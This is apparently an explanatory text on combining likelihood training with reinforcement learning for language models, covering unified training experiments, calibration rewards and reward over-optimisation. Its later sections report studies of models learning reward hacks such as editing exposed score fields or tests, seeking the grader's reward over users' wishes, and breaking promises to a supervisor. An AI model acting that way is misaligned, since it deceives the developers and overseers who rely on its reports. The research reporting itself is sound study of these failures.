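In active learning, a program has many unlabelled examples and chooses which ones a person should label. In reinforcement learning, a curiosity bonus is an extra reward for trying something unfamiliar. Hu and Xing write both as an addition to the experience function:

$$f_{\text{active}} = f_{\text{data}} + \lambda\, u(x), \qquad f_{\text{curious}} = \log Q + Q^{\text{in}},$$

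where $u(x)$ measures how informative an example is, often by the entropy of the model's prediction, and $Q^{\text{in}}$ is the expected total of future bonuses.

In active learning, the teacher picks an example with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda u(x)}$, where $u(x)$ is the classifier's uncertainty about the example. Suppose a classifier gives the likelier of two labels a probability of 0.5 on one sentence, 0.9 on another and 0.99 on a third. At $\lambda = 1$, the teacher picks these sentences 45%, 31% and 24% of the time. At $\lambda = 10$, it picks the most uncertain one 97% of the time. This is close to a 2007 algorithm by Şeyda Ertekin and colleagues, which always picks the most informative example from a random subset. Hu and Xing present their result as a rediscovery of that algorithm. Curiosity bonuses also existed before the standard equation.

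For a policy, the teacher is proportional to $p_\theta\,Q\,e^{Q^{\text{in}}}$. In the three-answer example, a bonus of $\ln 5 = 1.61$ for the rare answer C makes B and C equally likely in the teacher, which is the correction MARA makes at $\rho = 1$. Answer A has zero reward, so its probability in the teacher stays zero for any finite bonus. In this form, a curiosity bonus therefore cannot lead a learner through steps that never earn reward.

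The two additions also affect the trained model differently. Choosing informative examples changes which questions the person answers, but the classifier still learns the correct labels. A bonus changes what the policy learns to do, because the student imitates the teacher's preference for unfamiliar actions. Unless the bonus shrinks as those actions become familiar, the policy keeps choosing them after it has nothing left to learn from them.

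## Training on examples and rewards at the same time

Adding a data score to the logarithm of a reward gives a teacher that keeps only the answers both support. Developers can also give data and reward separate targets and train on a mixture of the two. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, after reward training made the model worse at tasks such as reading comprehension. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that each update added the likelihood gradient on pretraining text, multiplied by 27.8, to the reward gradient, and used eight times as many text examples as reward episodes.

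Developers have to find a coefficient like that by trial and error. Song and colleagues drop it in a method they call unified training, which treats reward training as one more source of text to fit. The developer then chooses only which data to use, in what proportions and when.

### One likelihood loss for every source

Each source $s$ has a distribution of prompts $g_s(x)$ and a target distribution of responses $q_s(y \mid x)$, which plays the part of the teacher. With mixture weights $\lambda_s$ that add up to 1, the loss is

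$$L(\theta) = -\sum_s \lambda_s\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim g_s}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q_s(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

| Source | Prompts | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining | empty | the text itself |
| Supervised fine-tuning | instructions | demonstrations |
| Reward training | problems with checkable answers | the model's own correct answers |

The last row relies on MaxRL, whose gradient is the likelihood gradient averaged over the model's successes. The weights may change during training. Ordinary staged training is the special case that puts all the weight on one source at a time. The 2018 interpolation algorithm moved gradually from examples to reward.

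The three-answer model shows what a mixture does when data and reward concern the same question. Suppose 95% of the training weight goes to the model's own correct answers and 5% to the data set, in which A, B and C have shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Repeated fitting converges to (0.010, 0.371, 0.619). The wrong answer A keeps 1%. B and C settle in the data's ratio of 3 to 5 because they earn the same reward, so even a small amount of data determines the proportions between them. Adding the scores gave nearly the same result, (0, 0.375, 0.625), but the two methods treat a correct answer missing from the data differently. Adding scores removes it at once, while under the mixture it shrinks by about 4% per round. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the text and the reward problems are different, so one affects the other only through the shared parameters.

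REINFORCE fits the same target as MaxRL. Its gradient for a prompt is the MaxRL gradient times the pass rate $p(x)$, so the two methods differ only in how much weight they give each prompt. For two equally common prompts with pass rates of 0.05 and 0.90, the weights are as follows.

| Method | Weight of a prompt | Share of the hard prompt | Share of the easy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $p(x)$ | 5% | 95% |
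| GRPO, large groups | $\sqrt{p(x)/(1-p(x))}$ | 7% | 93% |
| MaxRL | 1 | 50% | 50% |

These weights multiply $\nabla \log p(x)$, so each equals the earlier weight on $\nabla p(x)$ times the pass rate. The scheme also covers graded rewards. For the tail objective of Ramasubramanian and colleagues, the target is a sample from the model's outputs whose reward exceeds a randomly chosen threshold. Song and colleagues acknowledge that clipping and KL penalties, which GRPO uses in practice, do not necessarily preserve the likelihood form.

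### Weights on tokens

The training program receives only sequences of tokens and a weight for each token's log-likelihood. Tokens of ordinary text have weight 1. Tokens in prompts and wrong answers have weight 0. Each token in a correct answer has weight $1/\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the share of the sampled answers that were correct. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, their tokens have weight 4, and if only one is correct, its tokens have weight 16. The program divides the weighted sum by the number of tokens outside the prompts, including those in wrong answers.

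Reward training in this format resembles ordinary data fitting, except that the data set changes with the model. On a fixed data set, a falling loss means a better fit, but the loss on a model's own successes also falls when its answers become less varied. Three models that never answer A all have a pass rate of 1, yet the loss is 0.69 for one that splits its answers equally between B and C, 0.45 for one that answers B five times as often as C, and 0 for one that always answers B. When samples are plentiful and come from the current model, each update follows the gradient of a fixed quantity, a weighted sum of the text's log-likelihood and the average log pass rate. In the working system, generation and training run in parallel, so the samples are out of date. In the batches Song and colleagues inspected, the answers came from copies of the model 12 to 44 updates old. Training then fits the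 successes of an older model, which is still a likelihood problem but no longer exactly MaxRL.

When weights are never negative, training also doesn't directly lower the probability of a sampled wrong answer, which falls only because correct answers gain probability. The baseline in the original MaxRL algorithm does lower it directly. Omitting the baseline makes no difference on average when samples are plentiful and come from the current model, but it does with a finite batch or samples from an older model.

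### Puzzles and a model trained from scratch

To study the whole pipeline, Song and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of general text. Its reward task was a logic puzzle in which the model must use a list of clues to work out which floor of a tower each person lives on. For midtraining, a symbolic solver generated 510 million tokens of worked solutions. These solutions contained phrases like "Ava's best friend" and "the person on the highest floor", but never combined them, as in "the best friend of the person on the highest floor". Such combinations appeared only in reward training, which lasted 6,000 updates for puzzles with 8 or 9 people and 12,000 when puzzles with 10 or 11 people were added, with 512 sampled answers per update.

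In staged training, the model trained on the solutions one, two or four times between pretraining and reward training, at two learning rates. Unified training mixed 133 million to 2.14 billion tokens of solutions into the last fifth of pretraining, repeating the corpus up to four times, and added 4 to 64 solutions to every reward update.

The best staged model solved 24.5% of the smaller puzzles with one attempt and 73.5% with sixteen. On the larger puzzles it solved 16.9% and 64.8%. The best unified models beat the staged model's single-attempt accuracy on both sizes, and on puzzles with 12 people, which neither training set contained. Song and colleagues plot these scores without listing them, so the size of the lead is hard to state. They tried at least 25 unified configurations but only six staged ones, so the best unified model is more likely to have benefited from luck. Mixing solutions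 into pretraining helped consistently. Adding more of them during reward training helped on the larger puzzles, but on the smaller ones an intermediate amount worked best.

Before reward training, the staged model solved 1.9% of the smaller puzzles and the most heavily mixed unified model solved 1.3%. A comparison at that point would have been misleading about which model was better after reward training, as it was for next-token rewards.

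Runs with the same number of updates can use different amounts of computation, because each extra solution takes time to process. When Song and colleagues counted all the computation, including pretraining, staged training was more accurate at intermediate budgets, and unified training was more accurate at the smallest and largest. On 12-person puzzles, unified training was ahead at almost every budget. They describe coverage inconsistently, saying in the main text that staged training uses computation more efficiently, but in an appendix that it leads only at intermediate budgets.

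The models differed most in what they forgot. The table shows their loss on unseen general text and their average score on five general benchmarks, both measured before reward training.

| Model | Loss on general text | Benchmark average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 2.537 | 42.4 |
| Unified, five mixtures | 2.537 to 2.540 | 41.9 to 42.4 |
| Staged, least forgetting | 4.135 | 38.5 |
| Staged, best at puzzles after reward training | 12.356 | 35.1 |

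A model that gave all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability would have a loss of 10.8, so the staged model that was best at puzzles had become worse than random guessing at predicting ordinary text. This case is extreme because its midtraining used only puzzle solutions. A developer who used varied text at that stage would see much less forgetting.

Two further tests separated the effect of mixing the sources from the effect of using a single loss. Adding some general text during reward training lowered the loss on such text in all eight comparisons, but usually also lowered puzzle accuracy and coverage. The other test kept the same mixture but averaged the text loss and the reward loss separately, then combined them with a fixed coefficient, as InstructGPT's developers did. Neither way of combining them was consistently better. The separate losses were often better on the 10-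 and 11-person puzzles, although their best coefficient varied across configurations. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from overlapping the sources in training, and the single loss mainly avoids the need to tune a coefficient.

### Mathematics and a varied corpus

The second set of experiments is closer to normal practice. The model has 0.76 billion parameters and had already trained on 354.5 billion tokens of general text and 17.7 billion of curated text. It then trained on about 12,000 mathematics problems for 12,000 reward updates. Unified training added text from a further 240-million-token corpus of web pages, mathematics, code and reasoning, at a constant share of the tokens. Staged training used the same corpus before the reward updates began. Mathematics scores average MATH-500 and GSM8K, and coding scores average two sets of short Python tasks. SciQ tests school science.

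| Model | Maths, pass@1 | Maths, pass@32 | Change in loss on unseen corpus text | SciQ | Coding, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 12.2 | 57.7 | 0 | 51.0 | 16.5 |
| Staged | 24.2 | 68.6 | +0.047 | 53.0 | 20.6 |
| Unified, no text | 24.8 | 68.9 | +0.074 | 50.2 | 20.3 |
| Unified, 0.5% text | 24.3 | 68.3 | −0.087 | 62.0 | 16.5 |
| Unified, 2% text | 24.0 | 69.6 | −0.127 | 67.0 | 15.4 |
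| Unified, 5% text | 23.9 | 69.7 | −0.147 | 65.1 | 15.9 |

Here mixing did not improve single-attempt accuracy in mathematics, and it raised coverage by about one point. It had a clear benefit on the corpus, where the loss fell below its starting value, so the model kept learning from the text as well as retaining it. Science scores also rose by up to 17 points. Reward training on mathematics alone had raised coding accuracy by about four points, and mixing in text removed that gain, although coding coverage was slightly higher with the text.

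Concentrating the text early in training raised some task scores but kept less of the reduction in corpus loss. A schedule that started at 2% text and fell to zero halfway through had the same average share of text as a constant 0.5%, but ended with 18.9% on coding instead of 16.5% and 64.3% on SciQ instead of 62.0%. Maths scores hardly changed. Unexpectedly, removing the three designated code sources, about a quarter of the corpus, raised coding accuracy from 16.5% to 18.7% under constant mixing.

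Song and colleagues then trained the staged model and four unified ones on 20,000 Python problems for 4,000 updates, without any added text. All the unified models started behind the staged model on coding and finished ahead on single-attempt accuracy. The 5% model scored 32.7% against the staged model's 29.8% on the larger test, and 25.0% against 22.9% on the smaller, 164-problem test. Its coverage with sixteen attempts on the larger test was 58.5% against 52.1%. Part of this advantage could come from other differences in the system, such as the older samples, because the starting models did not include the unified run without text. But the gains on the larger test mostly grew with the share of text, which suggests the text helped. On general questions from physics, chemistry, business and history, the 2% and 5% models also started behind and finished ahead in accuracy, though the 5% model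 had slightly lower coverage than the staged one.

These results come from small models, most trained on one reward task at a time. The larger model solves only 17% of MATH-500. Song and colleagues found no mixture or schedule that was best for every purpose, and they offer no rule for predicting a good one at another scale.

### Which reward method to mix, and whether a penalty would do

With 2% text, REINFORCE scored slightly higher than MaxRL on single-attempt maths (24.8% against 24.0%) but lower on pass@32 (67.7% against 69.6%). It also had a lower corpus loss and a higher SciQ score (71.7% against 67.0%). MaxRL had better coverage, and REINFORCE had better corpus loss and SciQ scores, in all six settings tested.

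The weights probably explain part of this pattern. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, MaxRL gives them a total weight of 16, while plain REINFORCE gives them a total weight of 4. Each text token has a weight of 1 under both methods, so the same share of text has more relative weight with REINFORCE. Consistent with this, REINFORCE with 1% text lowered the corpus loss by 0.144, nearly the same as MaxRL with 5% text (0.147). But REINFORCE's coverage was still three points lower and its SciQ score five points higher, so the share of text cannot explain the whole pattern.

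The usual protection against drift is a KL penalty, which needs no extra text. Song and colleagues tried three penalty strengths, using the model before reward training as the reference. Stronger penalties slowed the forgetting, but the strongest also cut maths accuracy and coverage substantially. None matched the mixtures' combination of maths performance, lower corpus loss and better scores on SciQ and MMLU, a broad knowledge test. On coding, however, the weaker penalties gave higher accuracy than mixing.

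This is a limited test of penalties. The program added Schulman's estimate to the loss, which worked less well for Shah and colleagues than putting a log-ratio in the reward. The penalty also applies only to answers to maths problems, so it constrains the rest of the model's knowledge only indirectly. Finally, a penalty that holds a model near its starting point gives it nothing new to learn, whereas the corpus contains information that can improve it.

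### Demonstrations for problems the model cannot solve

A model that never solves a problem has no successes to fit. Mixing in unrelated text doesn't supply any, but a worked solution from another source does. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, which groups one solution by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 with seven answers by the model in training. Each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's average, so imitation fades as the model improves, without a schedule. If all seven of the model's answers fail, the average is 0.125, so the demonstration has weight $+0.875$ and each failure $-0.125$. If three of the seven succeed, the demonstration and the model's own successes all have weight $+0.5$. If all seven succeed, every weight is zero.

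The likelihood gradient would push up every token of the demonstration with equal force. LUFFY's basic version multiplies the push by the probability $p$ that the model already gives the token, because the method divides by the demonstrator's probability and sets that to 1 for convenience. Wu and colleagues introduced the same factor on purpose to stabilise supervised fine-tuning. In Yan and colleagues' mixture it caused trouble, since the model reinforced tokens it already favoured, ignored the unfamiliar ones and quickly lost variety. They replaced the factor $p$ with

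$$\frac{\gamma\, p}{(p+\gamma)^2}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1,$$

which raises the push on a token of probability 0.01 from 0.01 to 0.083 and lowers it on one of probability 0.9 from 0.9 to 0.09. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which uses LUFFY as a baseline, settled on the same $\gamma$ after testing 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2.

*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* defines its objective as the expected reward minus $\mu\,\mathrm{KL}(d \,\|\, p_\theta)$, where $d$ is the distribution of demonstrations. The gradient is the reward gradient plus $\mu$ times the likelihood gradient on the demonstrations. The algorithm, Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), samples eight answers per problem, then uses only likelihood training on the demonstration if none is correct and only reward training otherwise. Each group of developers ran its own comparison with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, and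 the scores are averages over the same six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Runs by LUFFY's developers | Runs by HPT's developers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.1 | 44.5 |
| Reward only | 45.5 | 43.1 |
| Imitation, then reward | 48.2 | 46.5 |
| Reward with an added imitation loss | 40.1 | not tested |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 49.8 |
| HPT | not tested | 52.7 |

The method with the added imitation loss matches the combined objective most closely, but it scored lower than either imitation or reward alone. Deciding when to imitate separately for each problem helped. A value of $\mu$ that depends on the problem could express this choice, but the derivation gives no rule for setting it. LUFFY's advantage also shrinks outside mathematics. On three tests of science and general knowledge, it scored 57.8, compared with 57.3 for reward alone and 44.8 for imitation followed by reward.

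Imitating more often also lowered HPT's scores with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model scored 41.9 when it imitated only if all eight answers were wrong, 38.7 when it imitated if at most one was correct, and 39.0 if at most two were. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored only 4.6 before training. For this model, HPT used the two-answer threshold and reached 18.2, compared with 9.6 for reward alone and 5.9 for imitation alone.

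## What a reward signal leaves out

Demonstrations help when a model earns no reward. Even when it does earn reward, the signal provides less information than a likelihood would. A reward depends only on the outcome, while a log-likelihood also depends on the probability the model gives that outcome. Likelihood training therefore has a built-in stopping point that reward training lacks.

### A score that is best at the truth

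A scoring rule grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if the true probability gets the best score on average. Log-likelihood is proper, and for two outcomes the proof is short. Suppose an event happens with probability $p$ and a model gives it probability $q$. The average log-likelihood and its slope are

$$S(q) = p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q), \qquad S'(q) = \frac{p-q}{q(1-q)}.$$

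The slope is positive for $q < p$, zero at $q = p$ and negative for $q > p$, so the only maximum is at the true probability. The score there is $p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is minus the entropy of the event. Any other forecast scores lower by the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$, as follows from the earlier split of the log-likelihood.

Now suppose the model gets one point for guessing correctly and guesses the event with probability $q$. Its average reward is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, which has a constant slope of $2p - 1$ in $q$. For $p = 0.7$, the two scores compare as follows.

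| Probability the model gives the event | Average log-likelihood | Average reward for a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.611 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | −0.765 | 0.66 |
| 1 | minus infinity | 0.70 |

If $q$ is the sigmoid of a single logit, the likelihood gradient with respect to that logit is $p - q$, which pushes $q$ back toward $p$ if it overshoots. The reward gradient is $q(1-q)(2p-1)$, which never changes sign as $q$ changes and fades only because the model stops sampling the other answer. Dong and colleagues' reward for predicting the next token behaves this way, while the reward in RLP is a gain in log-likelihood and so remains a proper scoring rule.

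The entropy is also the lowest average loss a model can reach. A model that reaches it on fresh data has matched the distribution, though nobody knows the exact entropy of natural text. A pass rate has a maximum of 1, but in the three-answer example every split between B and C reaches it. A learned reward model may have no known maximum score, so a rising reward curve does not show a developer when to stop.

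### Guessing against "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extend the argument to whole texts in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A model is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. Suppose the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability make up a share $a$ of its own output and a share $c$ of the corpus. If we multiply the probabilities of these texts by a factor $s$ and renormalise, the average log-likelihood changes at the rate $c - a$ when $s = 1$. A model that produces such texts 60% of the time when they make up 50% of the corpus can therefore raise its average log-likelihood by lowering their probabilities. Any model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end with $a$ close to $c$. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement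 learning and worse calibration after it.

Right-or-wrong grading also encourages guessing because it gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. An answer with confidence $c$ earns $c$ points on average and an abstention earns none, so guessing scores higher at any confidence above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked use this grading. The tenth may give partial credit.

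Their remedy is to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error and to state the threshold $t$ in the question. Answering with confidence $c$ then changes the expected score by $c - (1-c)\,t/(1-t)$, which is positive only when $c > t$. (For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3, though the paper prints 2.) Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and is 25% confident on each of the others.

| Cost of an error | Score if it answers everything | Score if it abstains on 40 |
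|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.25 ($t = 0.2$) | 62.5 | 60 |
| 1 ($t = 0.5$) | 40 | 60 |

The usual 0-or-1 grading ranks the model that makes 30 errors above the one that makes none. Reinforcement learning with the same reward has the same bias. Within a group of sampled answers, GRPO gives an honest abstention the same weight as a confident wrong answer.

### Making confidence part of the answer

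A reward can also pay for honest probabilities. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues have the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, minus the squared gap between $q$ and that result. The squared gap is the Brier score, another proper scoring rule. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the average reward is

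$$p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The best confidence is $q = p$, and the best answer is the one most likely to be right, since $p^2$ grows with $p$.

Log-likelihood would not work in place of the Brier score, even though it is a proper scoring rule. With honest confidence, the average reward would be $p$ minus the entropy of the result. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn $0.5 - 0.693 = -0.193$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. The model would therefore do better to be wrong on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Multiplying the reward for correctness by five lowers that threshold to about 2%, but no finite multiple removes it, because the log score has no lower limit. Likelihood training on a corpus avoids this problem because the corpus fixes which outcomes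 the model must predict, whereas here the model chooses the answer whose correctness it must forecast.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with GRPO and no KL penalty on 20,000 questions about supplied passages. In two thirds of the questions, some or all of the relevant passages were missing. Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of answers with similar confidence. The last two columns are averages over six other question sets.

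| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a second model that judges confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The second row is consistent with a model that always gives 100% confidence. Such a model's calibration error equals its error rate, which is 0.37 on the training task and 0.46 on the others.

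A low calibration error doesn't show that a model's confidence is useful, since a model that always gave 62% confidence would have an error near zero without separating right answers from wrong ones. The trained model's confidence ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 69% of the time, against 50% for chance, and its average squared gap between confidence and outcome is 0.21, against 0.24 for a constant 62%. On mathematics problems, the Brier reward cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant that began with supervised training on 500 examples was even better calibrated but lost much of its accuracy on other kinds of question.

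This puts a small data-fitting problem inside reinforcement learning. The checker's verdict is an observation, and the stated confidence is the probability the model assigns to it. The data change as the model improves, and Damani and colleagues suggest that adapting to these changes may be one reason the calibration carries over to new tasks.

### When the reward is a proxy

The Brier reward depends on the checker being right. Many tasks have no checker, so developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Training a language model hard to score well on this proxy eventually lowers the quality the proxy was meant to measure, an effect called over-optimisation.

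*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the standard measurement of the effect. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled the comparisons from which proxy models learned, and the researchers then watched the gold score while they optimised the proxy. Reinforcement learning and picking the best of $n$ samples both went too far eventually. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

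$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants with no connection to the weights in the standard equation. The score peaks at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$ and is back at its starting value at $\log d = \alpha/\beta$. If the curve holds that far, a model loses everything it gained by the time its KL divergence is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the divergence at the peak. The early part of the curve resembles the square-root growth that a tilted distribution produces when rewards are normally distributed.

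The same problem occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The best known, direct preference optimisation, maximises the likelihood of the human choices. With GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard, quality again rose and then fell as $d$ increased. The same formula fitted well, but so did a plain quadratic in $d$, so the exact shape remains uncertain. A likelihood loss gives only limited help here because it fits comparisons between answers rather than the answers themselves.

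The 2022 work also found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) aims to fill that gap by finding a law for the performance developers can reach with a faulty reward, whatever caused the fault.

### Errors that a KL penalty cannot contain

The usual defence against reward exploitation is a KL penalty, which is meant to limit it by keeping the model close to its reference. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso show that whether this works depends on how quickly errors in the reward become rarer as they get larger. The errors are light-tailed if this happens at least exponentially fast, and heavy-tailed if it happens more slowly than any exponential.

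The tails matter because rare, large errors in the reward can raise its average without making the outputs better. Suppose a policy copies the reference 99.9% of the time and otherwise produces outputs that are no better than average but whose reward is too high by at least a million. The average reward goes up by about 1,000 or more.

| Chance that the error exceeds $M$ under the reference | Chance for $M$ = 1,000,000 | KL divergence of the new policy |
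|---|---|---|
| $1/M^2$ (heavy tail) | $10^{-12}$ | 0.02 |
| $e^{-M}$ (light tail) | $e^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ | 1,000 |

With the heavy tail, the reward gained from the exploit exceeds the penalty at any temperature $\rho$ below about 50,000, and a larger $M$ lowers the penalty. Some policies can therefore earn arbitrarily high reward with no more real value than the reference. With the light tail, the penalty grows as fast as the reward.

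Kwa and colleagues prove that with light-tailed errors the best policies reach arbitrarily high true value as the penalty weakens, but light tails alone do not guarantee this. If the true value $V$ and the error $X$ are normally distributed, tilting by the reward $V + X$ changes the average of $V$ by $\mathrm{Cov}(V, V+X)/\rho$. This change is positive when the error is unrelated to the value, but negative when the error is large enough and highest where the value is lowest. Such an error may help explain the falling gold scores, since the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light tails. The work on direct alignment reports one error that is related to the content of an answer, which is that weaker models rely more on simple features such as length.

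Heavy-tailed errors therefore remain a possible problem with future rewards. They cannot arise from a checker that returns only 0 or 1, because its error is never larger than 1. But on hard problems, the answers such a checker wrongly accepts can still outnumber the correct ones. Suppose it accepts a trick that the reference model uses once in 1,000 answers. If the model solves the problem properly 30% of the time, tricks make up 0.3% of the accepted answers. If it solves the problem properly once in 10,000 attempts, they make up 91%. The KL penalty does not help, because it keeps the accepted answers in the same proportions as in the reference model.

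### What reward training selects for

The trick's initial frequency and its reward determine how far it spreads. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows this idea from population genetics to forecast a training run. A behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helped predict its frequency afterwards, but the frequency could change dramatically during training. Adding the behaviour's average reward advantage made the forecast more accurate. When the report's equation is applied to the reward itself, it predicts that reward under GRPO rises in proportion to the standard deviation of rewards within a group of answers. For a right-or-wrong reward that is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the same quantity as the GRPO push on a single score. With one constant fitted on one run, the predicted gains of individual reward components had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

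The reward curve may not show which behaviour is spreading. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports four controlled tests in which language models learned shortcuts, such as overstating how correct an answer is or editing an exposed score field. In some cases, the ordinary performance score stayed level or rose while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts were harder to remove once the model had learned them.

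A more general shortcut is to work out what the grader rewards and do that, whatever users or developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a well-behaved model act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model had learned about its grader.

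They generated about 4,600 documents, such as articles and memos, that describe a grader with one preference in coding style, for example for compact list expressions over loops. About as many others describe users who prefer the opposite. One copy of the model trained on this collection by ordinary next-token likelihood, and a second copy trained on a collection with the preferences exchanged. The documents never show a model acting on them, so imitation cannot explain a change in behaviour. The measure is the difference between the two copies in how often they use the style:

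$$\text{rate}(\text{grader for, users against}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader against, users for}).$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The test needs an opposing party because, in an earlier design with only one party, models inferred that the others shared its preference, so the test could not show whom the model was trying to please.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, whether the grader was paired with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps within pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

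They then repeated the experiment with honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In each condition, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Stage of training | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
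|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any documents. The large change came from the documents that described honesty as rewarded, so the model's honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader.

To check the method, they used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks, where the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style preference, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had also judged the weaker cheater. The study's main weakness is that the growth over training comes from a single run. The tasks were also short, and a null result on a new model could mean either that it does not seek reward or that it did not learn from the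 documents.

That ambiguity affects the first replication attempt. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) ran the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Differences between the training runs could also explain the result.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the hypothesis that more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and that enough variety can make it dominant even if it starts out very rare.

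A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every update doubles the weight of each strategy that succeeds in the current environment. Each habit that works in only one environment starts 1,000 times as common as the general strategy of studying the grader. After 20 updates in one environment, that environment's habit and the general strategy have both doubled 20 times, so the habit is still 1,000 times as common. If the 20 updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each habit doubles twice and the general strategy doubles 20 times, so the general strategy ends up about 260 times as common as each habit. Testing such arguments requires measurements of what makes a trait spread in real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces Trait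 Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups and models.

### Errors that a reward can correct

Likelihood has the opposite weakness, because it trains a model to match the corpus, including its mistakes. In the three-answer example, a model that fits the data perfectly gives the wrong answer A 20% of the time, and a larger sample from the same source only makes that figure more precise. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that base models repeat errors from their training text, and that later training, which includes reward, reduces some of them, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

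A model trained on an error-free corpus can still make false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear there exactly once, a calibrated base model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions. A model with no information about someone's birthday maximizes log-likelihood by spreading its probability over all 365 dates, but each sampled answer names one date, which is almost always wrong. Likelihood training teaches a model to abstain only as often as abstentions appear in the corpus, whereas a reward that penalizes errors can teach it to abstain whenever its confidence is too low.

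Reward can also spread good behaviour beyond the tasks it covers. OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that call for desirable traits, and the AI news site The Decoder reports that the improvement carried over to other areas. Reward can thus reinforce good habits as well as shortcuts, when those habits earn the reward.

All of these corrections need a source of judgement that is better than the corpus, such as a program that checks proofs. A reward model trained on human preferences is less certain to be better, because it is itself fitted by maximum likelihood to a data set of people's choices. If those people hold a misconception that also appears in the corpus, the reward will reinforce it.
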